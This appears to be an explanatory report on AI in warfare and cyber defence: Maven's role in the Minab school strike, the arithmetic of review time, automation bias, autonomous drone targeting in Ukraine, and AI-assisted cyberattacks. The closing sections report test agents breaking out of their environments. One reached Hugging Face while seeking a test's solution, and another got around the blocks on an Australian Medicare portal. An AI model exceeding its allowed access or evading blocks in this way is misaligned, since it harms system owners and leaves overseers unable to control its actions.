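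The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and that it had a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018. A US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. That database still listed the site as a military facility when staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

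The original mistake was therefore human and years old. Early reports went further and placed no blame on AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials who blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. According to Klare, officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

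The officials who described the investigation in September gave AI a larger role. They said some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, because Maven may have worked as designed while people relied on it for a check it didn't perform. The public evidence supports overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, but it does not show that AI mistook a school for a military base.

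Lack of time and staff were other causes. The White House wanted an overwhelming first blow, and Maven did in several minutes much of the target-list preparation that used to take hours. Hegseth had already cut several of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Target vetting, a separate check on whether the intelligence is accurate, is optional, and it is unclear whether Centcom did it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target.

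The full report could still change this account. It had been nearly complete for months when Hegseth's advisers said in October that they intended to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

### Five minutes or thirty seconds

A simple calculation shows how quickly human review can shrink:

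Time per target = (reviewers × length of shift) / recommendations

If a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and ten reviewers each work an eight-hour shift without breaks, they have 4.8 minutes for each target. If better software raises the number of recommendations to 10,000 a day, the time per target falls to just under 29 seconds, not much more than the 20 seconds reported for Lavender. The army would need 100 reviewers to get back to 4.8 minutes, and 625 to spend half an hour on each target.

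The one person left on Centcom's civilian-harm team would also have had 29 seconds per target if they had reviewed the first day's 1,000 targets in a single shift. In practice, staff can check many fixed targets weeks before a war. They can also spend five seconds on a well-known radar station and an hour on a building in the middle of a town. But they can only divide their time this way if they know which targets are doubtful, and the database listed the Minab school as an ordinary military site.

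The reviewers are useful because they prevent bad strikes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. With an hour for each target, the reviewers might reject 80 of the wrong ones. With 20 seconds, they might reject only five, and the army would carry out the other 95. Removing the reviewers then would raise the number of bad strikes only from 95 to 100. The software would still be a tool, but the results would be nearly the same as those of an agent that attacked everything on its list. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

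Tools still differ from agents. If the staff go home, a tool's recommendations go unused, while an agent keeps acting. A commander can also restore human control over a tool by slowing down or adding reviewers, without changing any software. But the wartime pressures that favor agents also favor spending less time on review. A government could promise to use only tools, keep that promise, and still let its reviewers' time fall from an hour to 20 seconds.

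Hasty approval can also become an argument for removing the reviewers. If they accept 99 percent of recommendations, a commander may conclude that the software is excellent and the reviewers are unnecessary, even though the rate would be just as high if the software were mediocre and nobody was really checking. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said in May 2026 that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend", according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Approval rates can't provide that confidence, so an army would need to thoroughly investigate a sample of recommendations, including approved ones, and count the errors.

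Newer software may further increase the number of recommendations. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a system that would use AI agents to generate options. A person could still approve each strike, as before, but agents would have done more of the work that the person is supposed to check.

### Automation bias

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the software, and the revised US targeting doctrine includes a warning against over-reliance on AI output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), reports the largest experiment on this problem in a security setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft. Some then received advice from an AI system and others from a human analyst, and they could keep or change their answers. The experiment also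 varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among people who knew a lot. An army that gives thousands of officers a short course on a new AI system could therefore move them from distrust to overconfidence. However, the participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so trained officers might behave differently.

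*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), a newer experiment, suggests that professionals with some AI training are also vulnerable. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six medical cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors' diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower than the others'. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

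The US Army had a deadly lesson in automation bias during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its Patriot air defense system can either recommend a launch or fire by itself. On March 23, a Patriot battery's software misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. On April 2, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre explains that the software had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, without realizing that in automatic mode this was enough to make them fire.

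The Patriot was effectively a tool in the first case and an agent in the second, and people trusted a false reading both times. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training. So an accident with the Army's own system led to pressure for more human control, as the two-state game would predict, but the Patriot kept its automatic mode for attacks by large numbers of missiles.

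### Using AI to check people

The Minab strike can also be used to argue for more AI. Albergotti points out that an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have turned up the school. Software can do both for thousands of targets without tiring. The Decoder describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public services like Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. According to a person familiar with the work quoted by the Los Angeles Times, it has already caught some anomalies.

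A check like this could let reviewers spend much more time on each flagged target. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags eight of them along with 50 that are fine. If the ten reviewers looked only at those 58, they would have over 80 minutes for each instead of 4.8. The other two wrong targets would get no human review, so the army would still need to spot-check the unflagged targets. The 50 false alarms would do little harm, because they lead to a delay and a second look, while a false recommendation can lead to a strike.

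The software must also have information that the original list lacked. Rereading the main database would not have revealed the error at Minab, because the database still listed the site as a military facility. New images help only if the software can interpret them. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 percent overall for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Newer models are probably better, but the gap was large enough that an army should test them before relying on them. It should also tell staff which errors the software looks for, since some people at Centcom apparently believed that Maven already made such checks.

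Congress may bring these tools under rules written for autonomous weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The change would cover much of the software that recommends targets, which the directive now excludes. But the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" would do little to improve a review that lasts 29 seconds per target unless the Pentagon also set a minimum review time or required enough staff.

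## Ukraine: drones that lose their radio link

The officers who approved targets in Gaza and Iran often had too little time to check them. In Ukraine, a drone pilot may find the right target but lose control of the drone in the last few seconds because a Russian jammer cuts her radio link. Both sides now commonly use software that finishes the attack without the pilot.

### How jamming creates demand for autonomy

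A first-person-view (FPV) drone uses radio to send live video to its pilot and receive steering commands. A jammer drowns out these signals by broadcasting a stronger one on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from March 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers. It describes large Russian jammers that cover wide areas and portable ones that protect a valuable target within 200 to 300 meters.

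An ordinary FPV drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers 250 meters in nine seconds. If it loses its radio link that far from its target, nobody can steer it for those nine seconds, so it will probably miss. Software can solve this by keeping the drone pointed at one spot in the camera image for that time. The software doesn't need to plan, or even to tell a tank from a tractor.

Pilots lose contact for other reasons too. Hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and Ukraine's own jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones. Some newer drones use a Starlink satellite terminal instead, but a steep dive can break that connection, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The article relays a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment.

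A pilot has close control of a remotely flown drone until someone jams its radio link, and then nobody controls it. If an army required its pilots to be able to intervene until impact, the enemy could defeat every drone that relied on radio by switching on a jammer. Jamming therefore pushes armies toward autonomy more strongly than the need for speed does, because waiting for approval slows an attack, while losing the link usually makes it fail.

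### What the software takes over

Software can take over navigating a drone, steering its final approach, recognizing targets or choosing between them. These functions need to be considered separately because a drone can have one without the others, and they leave the pilot with very different amounts of control.

In 2026, both sides' drones navigate without satellite signals. A person still chooses the destination, but the drone typically works out where it is by comparing its camera images with stored satellite maps. Ukraine's long-range drones need this because they must cross a jammed strip about 60 kilometers wide along the border, often on routes with more than 1,000 waypoints.

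With target lock, software takes over from the pilot for the final approach. In a system that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, the pilot finds a truck in the video and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, and the software tracks the truck and steers the drone into it. Zhluktenko said in August 2026 that many Ukrainian drones have such a function.

A drone with target lock is an AI agent with a human in the loop. Directive 3000.09 would class it as semi-autonomous because a pilot chose the specific target, such as a truck. But if a bus stops next to the truck after the drone loses its radio link, nobody can call off the attack.

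Automatic recognition software marks likely vehicles and soldiers in the video, sometimes before the pilot notices them. By early 2025, Ukrainian units were using it, mostly in basic forms, and its average range in combat had grown from 300 meters to about one kilometer. If the software only draws boxes and the pilot chooses among them, it is a tool, much like the electricity company's alert list.

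A drone selects its own target when its makers connect target recognition directly to the final approach, with no pilot in between. Such drones were still rare in 2026, and most of the evidence concerns tests and Russian experiments. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, came close to this kind of targeting. People chose the bases and planned the routes, but Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue on a planned route, and that their warheads armed automatically on detecting targets, according to УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*.

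### Hit rates, cost and numbers

The best available figures on target lock and similar guidance come from CSIS, which estimates that around 10 to 20 percent of drones hit their targets without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent do with it. Interviewees from several military organizations and companies agreed on these numbers, but some of them sell the software, and the figures don't come from a controlled trial.

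The software also helps beginners much more than experts, who already succeed more often. Frontline operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. A hit may also do less damage than expected, because the drone reliably reaches the tank but not necessarily its weakest part.

The Fourth Law's module cost about $50 to $100. For illustration, suppose a drone costs $500 without it and $600 with it. If the module raises the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, the army's spending on drones falls from about $3,300 to $800 per hit. The module pays for itself once the hit rate passes 18 percent, so it would be a good purchase even if the manufacturers were exaggerating a great deal. It also saves training time, since soldiers can learn to use such functions in half an hour to a day.

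In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Total drone numbers have risen since. The armed forces were to receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to then defense minister Denys Shmyhal, quoted in ArmyInform's *By the end of this year, the Armed Forces of Ukraine will* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026) reported that contracts in the first half of 2026 were worth twice as much as those a year earlier.

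The share with AI guidance is harder to establish for 2026. Zhluktenko said only "many", and Defense One (2026) reported only that AI products control an increasing number of drones and ground robots in at least some respects. The share is very likely well above 0.5 percent by now, but saying that most Ukrainian drones have AI guidance would be a guess.

### Russia's matching systems

Russia has made target lock standard on one of its main attack drones, the Molniya. Volunteers first built this small foam and plywood plane in garages, and the state later paid for mass production. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) found that all mass-produced versions have basic AI functions. After the operator locks on, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying it.

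Low cost matters more than sophistication here. The first Molniya reportedly cost about $300. A version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000, while the Lancet, an older Russian attack drone with similar capabilities, costs roughly $50,000. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 twin-engine Molniya-2s in September 2025 and only about 400 Lancets.

The V2U, another Russian drone, appears to search for targets and choose between them. Those Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had cellular modems that an operator could have used to contact them. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link, so there was no signal to jam and nobody could stop them remotely. Bondar concluded that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat.

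Much of the physical evidence comes from Ukrainian examiners, whose country benefits if its allies are alarmed. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. This does not prove that the drones acted on their own, because the versions without modems had not yet appeared and an operator may have been involved.

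The best-documented case is an attack in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, which killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarizes the New York Times' investigation. Russian operators sent the drone to a particular gas station, where its software was supposed to choose a target, probably the propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) identifies the drone as a Molniya, so Russia seems to be adding target selection to a cheap plane that already has target lock.

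Investigators relied partly on similar drones from other attacks, which had small Nvidia computers and no antennas for remote control. A drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route rather than picking its own targets, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. Unencrypted code provided stronger evidence, because it showed which kinds of object the software was supposed to recognize and attack. A pilot watching the video might have avoided the building or aborted the attack. But people had chosen to attack a gas station in a city, and a pilot who shared that aim could also have killed civilians.

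### A cable instead of a radio

Both armies also have a way to beat jamming that needs no AI and keeps the pilot in control. A fiber-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries the video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam, and the pilot can break off the attack until the last moment.

These drones dominated the battlefield while commanders waited for AI guidance to improve, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*. This is good evidence that jamming doesn't automatically force an army to use autonomous weapons, since the army can choose to keep its pilots connected, at least over short distances.

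The cable adds weight, which reduces the explosives the drone can carry and shortens its flight. The drone also can't fly farther than the cable reaches, so the pilot or the equipment at the other end has to stay fairly close to the enemy. That is dangerous because, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Russia has formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt Ukrainian drone operators.

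Fiber-optic drones also don't ease Ukraine's shortage of soldiers, because each one still needs a pilot's full attention for the whole flight. Ukrainian frontline units are staffed at only 50 to 60 percent of their intended strength, and some at as little as 30 percent, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*. If software let one soldier handle five drones, the army would need far fewer pilots, but each pilot would have less time to examine every target. Jamming explains why Ukraine wants target lock, but the shortage of soldiers better explains its interest in drones that need hardly any piloting.

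### What Ukraine says about human approval

Ukraine's political leaders have said openly that they want drones to be more autonomous. Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister and later defense minister, called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step", according to One News Page's *Drone advances in Ukraine could bring dawn of killer robots*. He later told RBC-Ukraine that the aim was to let operators work from any city in the country and "eventually implement autonomy".

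People closer to the fighting are more cautious. Bondar said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that every military branch she had spoken to wanted humans in the loop because it did not yet trust the technology. Zhluktenko said that humans remain substantially involved in all the systems now deployed. This caution is mostly about reliability, like Amodei's objection to putting Claude in autonomous weapons, so more reliable software would weaken it.

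Officially, Ukraine doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It takes part in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and has supported resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). These positions are compatible with target lock. As a country under attack, Ukraine also has an interest in rules that would bind its enemy.

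The domestic rules are less clear. Small Wars Journal reported that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, which can't be literally true because many of its drones have target lock. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) describes a narrower and more plausible ban on fully autonomous final targeting of people. But Bondar told GZERO Media that Ukraine had no legislation on military AI, only a nonbinding white paper promising to respect international law and not to limit military AI. So the ban is probably a policy the government could change without parliament. Officials said at a press event in June 2026 that decision-makers were already discussing looser rules with defense companies.

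At the same event, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine had broken this limit once, in 2024. He said soldiers sent ten quadcopters toward Russian positions near Chasiv Yar in a "Terminator" mode, with no video or radio connection. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy has a commercial reason to advertise what his industry can do. If he is right, the public learned about the test two years later, and only because he chose to describe it.

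### Recognition errors, friendly fire and law

Recognition errors are the main obstacle to letting drones choose targets. CEPA reports that trees can confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes the glint of a puddle for a vehicle. When real targets are scarce, even a low error rate can mean that most of the targets the software marks are false. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 200 harmless objects and one tank, and the software detects the tank but mistakes 1 percent of the harmless objects for tanks. It will mark two false targets and one real one. A pilot can dismiss the false ones at a glance, but a drone that attacks the first object it marks will be wrong two times out of three.

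Target lock largely avoids this problem because the pilot has already recognized the target. That helps explain why target lock spread much faster than automatic target selection, although the two can run on similar hardware.

An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* also warned that an error during a 200-kilometer flight could turn a drone into a threat to friendly forces or civilians, and expected operators to remain necessary in the medium term. Commanders can reduce the danger by releasing such drones only over ground where they believe only the enemy is present. Fully autonomous attacks are therefore most tempting in the emptied strip along the front, and much harder to justify near a city. Russia's attack in Zaporizhzhia suggests that it accepts more risk to Ukrainian civilians than Ukraine does.

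Cost is a weaker barrier. The Nvidia computer in the Russian drones sells for several hundred dollars, which could more than double the price of the cheapest Molniya but adds little to the price of a $50,000 weapon. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, but resellers do. Law restrains Russia even less. A draft Russian AI law from March 2026 exempts defense and security, as the EU's AI Act does. The title of Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) sums up Moscow's position on autonomous weapons.

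### After the war

Target lock will probably outlast the war. It is cheap and easy to learn, and an army that removed it would have to assume its next enemy had no jammers. Horowitz, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, counts greater autonomy against jamming among the innovations that reversed recent Russian gains, and other armies will draw the same lesson. It will also be harder to return to manual flight because soldiers who learned to use target lock in a day can't replace expert pilots.

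Autonomous target selection would be easier to give up, since few units depend on it and many commanders distrust it. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, June 2026) reported that pilots still fly drones by hand until they reach the target, and that the military hardly wants full autonomy even if it is technically possible. Peace would also reduce the supply of new combat footage, which recognition software needs for regular retraining as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. The software would therefore become less reliable, while target lock would be largely unaffected.

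But it would be hard to confirm that a rival had given it up. A software update could turn a drone that waits for a pilot's choice into one that doesn't, and the two would look the same to an inspector. Small Wars Journal argues that states may not wait for proof that others have such weapons before adapting. In the two-state game, a rumor like Kokhanovskyy's could raise p as much as a confirmed deployment would.

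Companies will also push for more autonomy. In October, LB.ua published an interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, under a headline saying that the development can no longer be stopped. His company sells the guidance modules and plans to move from target lock through automatic targeting to drones that take off, bomb a target and return without any radio contact. A Ukrainian government that wanted pilots to keep choosing the targets would have to stop that sequence partway, while Russia was free to continue.

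## Cybersecurity: AI agents as defenders and as a source of incidents

Ukraine's drones need software that can act alone because the enemy can cut their radio link. Network defenders can normally reach their own machines, so the case for autonomy in cyber defense is mostly about speed. Attacks by people using AI agents rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, which strengthened that case and pushed governments toward more autonomy. Governments also learned that year that AI companies' own agents had broken into real systems that nobody had told them to attack, and these accidents pushed governments toward more control.

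### Intrusions in under three hours

ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026, uses several AI agents to find weaknesses in a computer network. Its developers built it for penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into an organization's systems so that the organization can fix the flaws they find, but attackers were using it within weeks. The FBI reported in November that some intruders had gained privileged access less than three hours after picking a target, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). One campaign against South Korean financial institutions stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. The original program disappeared from the software-sharing site GitHub on October 8, but copies and a commercial edition remained available.

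On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some had breached systems or made services unavailable, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks* says the methods weren't new, but attackers now needed only minutes to find weaknesses that had gone unnoticed for years.

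On December 5, the FBI issued a broader warning that attackers had been using AI tools against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October, with limited human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* connects the warning to break-ins at an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and the Agriculture Department. Officials increasingly suspect hackers affiliated with China, which denies it. People still direct the attack tools, according to Mynet's *FBI'dan yapay zeka uyarısı geldi*, so a human chooses the victim and the agents carry out much of the attack.

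Researchers at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory had expected attackers and defenders to push each other toward using agents. In *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking agent in a simulated network, trained a defending agent against it, and then kept retraining each in turn. Each side could catch up by retraining. But the researchers warned that if attackers could invent new methods in minutes, retraining might be too slow, and defenders might resort to breaking into the attackers' computers. Defenders who started with defensive agents could therefore end up using offensive ones.

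### What good practice already stops

A fast attack doesn't always require a fast defense. The attackers mostly relied on default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weaknesses in the interfaces between programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. CyberScoop reported that the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. If the electricity company's remote login page can't be reached from the public internet, an agent's ability to try 10,000 passwords a minute doesn't help it get in from there.

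Much of the NCSC's advice is of this kind, such as limiting how many requests an account can make and planting decoys that no legitimate user would touch. The decoys warn defenders and waste the agent's time. Australia's Department of Home Affairs gave government agencies similar advice and told them they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

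This is probably the best argument for using only tool-style AI in cyber defense, because it removes much of the need for speed. Unfortunately, it depends on organizations doing things they have neglected for years. In the year to August 2026, 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC recommends the basics first, but it expects AI and agentic defense to become the best answer in time.

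### Where human approval costs time

The emergency over PHP, a programming language that runs around 70 percent of websites, shows that human approval delays some parts of a defense but hardly slows the search for flaws. Researchers can search a copy of the code without changing anything on anyone's server. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif found two critical flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that they used an AI model, although a person decided where to look.

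Fixing the flaws took much longer. PHP's maintainers received the first report on August 1 and released the fixes 81 days later, on October 21, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026). They had known about the underlying problem for two years but debated how to fix it without breaking other software. They had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Removing a final approval would have saved little of that time. Tool-style AI might have saved weeks by drafting and testing possible fixes.

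On October 20 Calif mistakenly published a video of a working attack, and the first scanning tool named after the flaws appeared about eight hours later, according to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*. The official fix came ten hours after that. Two days after the fix was released, more than 34.4 million PHP installations were still vulnerable, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. Some owners had to wait for their hosting company to install it, and others used versions so old that PHP offered no fix.

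Human checking did cause some of the delay at this stage. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how the hosting company wrote its own fixes for old versions, then tested and twice reviewed them before installation. A bad fix could have broken many of the more than 6 million websites the company hosts. Chik's *A Defense-in-Depth Response to PHP2Shell* describes a similar choice at Akamai, which filters web traffic. Its new filter only raised alerts at first. After validating and tuning it, Akamai switched it to blocking in less than four hours. That is a long time when scanners are already running, but a faulty filter would have turned away ordinary visitors.

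People isolated systems quickly because they had some warning. Search Engine Journal's *Critical PHP Core Security Flaws Affect Websites, Including WordPress* (2026) reports that the Dutch parliament and cyber agency took their websites offline before the fix came out. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, took down the website that carried its own security advice. About three weeks later, security companies had recorded millions of attempted attacks but confirmed only a handful of break-ins. A working attack required detailed knowledge of the target server, and some experts concluded that the danger had been overblown.

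Requiring human approval does the most harm when an intruder is already inside a network and nobody is at work. Suppose an intruder enters a small electricity company's network at 1 a.m. and gains control of an administrator's account by 4 a.m. An analyst on duty would have plenty of time to approve a request to block the connection, but one who arrives at 8 a.m. would be four hours late. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five people who each work 40 hours. A large bank can afford that, but the electricity company may find it much cheaper to let an AI agent act without approval overnight. Unsupervised agents could therefore spread first among organizations with the fewest people to watch them.

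### National plans for defensive agents

The United Kingdom has the more ambitious national plan, Cyber Shield. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes it as a five-year program to build automated cyber defense on a national scale, with the NCSC providing the platform and data and industry building the tools. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the government has announced £60 million for the first phase. Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* explains that the NCSC imagines "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against threats in real time. A blue agent that blocks intruders by itself would be much like the hunter.

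Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said defenders can't just copy the way attackers use agents, because they risk breaking the systems they are supposed to protect. The agency has outlined a way to estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the safest ones first. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that these often involve advising a person rather than changing a system. Under this approach, automated defense would begin mostly as tool AI. Chismon also wanted more research on how to prove that an action is low-risk. Progress on that would make it easier to justify agents.

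The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) allows AI to carry out several prepared responses faster than people could review each step. It recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and says autonomous actions should be narrow, preapproved and reversible.

Blocking a suspicious connection fits both descriptions because it changes the state of the network but is narrow and easy to reverse. An organization could therefore cite the guidance to support either the approval blocker or a restricted version of the hunter. Preapproval also covers a type of action rather than a specific one, so the analyst who gave it may not be watching when the software acts. Reversing an action on the network also may not reverse its physical effects. The hunter could restore a substation's connection in a second, but that would not undo the harm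 if a hospital had already lost power.

Both countries joined the United States, Canada and New Zealand in publishing guidance on agents in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC's summary advises organizations to start with small trials and concludes that an agent is not ready for use if they can't "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. Like NSPM-11, the US memorandum on national security AI, this guidance accepts the use of agents but calls for control over them.

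### The breach of the Medicare portal

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that models it was testing had left their testing environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. The models were looking for the solution to the test. OpenAI then searched the records of billions of test and training runs for similar behavior and found that an agent had also broken into an Australian government website a few weeks earlier.

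That breach happened on June 19, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks. It read aggregate health statistics, internal file names and parts of program files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

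The task sounds like work for a tool, because OpenAI wanted an answer to a question about spending and the agent took actions only to find it. A government that bought an AI system for research might reasonably think it had bought a tool, even if the system was an agent that could open websites and try to get past their restrictions. Under Karnofsky's test of whether software displays or executes, the steps a system takes to reach its answer matter as much as the answer.

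News of the Medicare breach took three months to reach the Australian prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, it emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

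The controls failed at almost every step. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the agent, and nobody in Canberra detected it. Australia was also slow to respond to the email, for reasons unrelated to machine speed. The agency could have saved more than a day by having someone read the mailbox at night.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, Australian time. He told reporters that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He also wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

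Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests. Anthropic attributed its cases partly to a mistake in setting up the tests. The OpenAI models in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public versions. These accidents are therefore better evidence of how companies contain powerful models in testing than of how often a customer's agent would break into real systems.

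### Australia's new rules

The Australian government changed its position on regulating AI before it learned of the Medicare breach. In December 2025 its national AI plan dropped a proposal for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws instead, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. In July 2026 Albanese promised national AI standards. The breach gave the government more reason to make those standards strict.

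On November 10 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review he had ordered after the breach. A new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on AI companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government will also consider a "failure to prevent" offense for a company whose model causes harm that reasonable steps could have prevented, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

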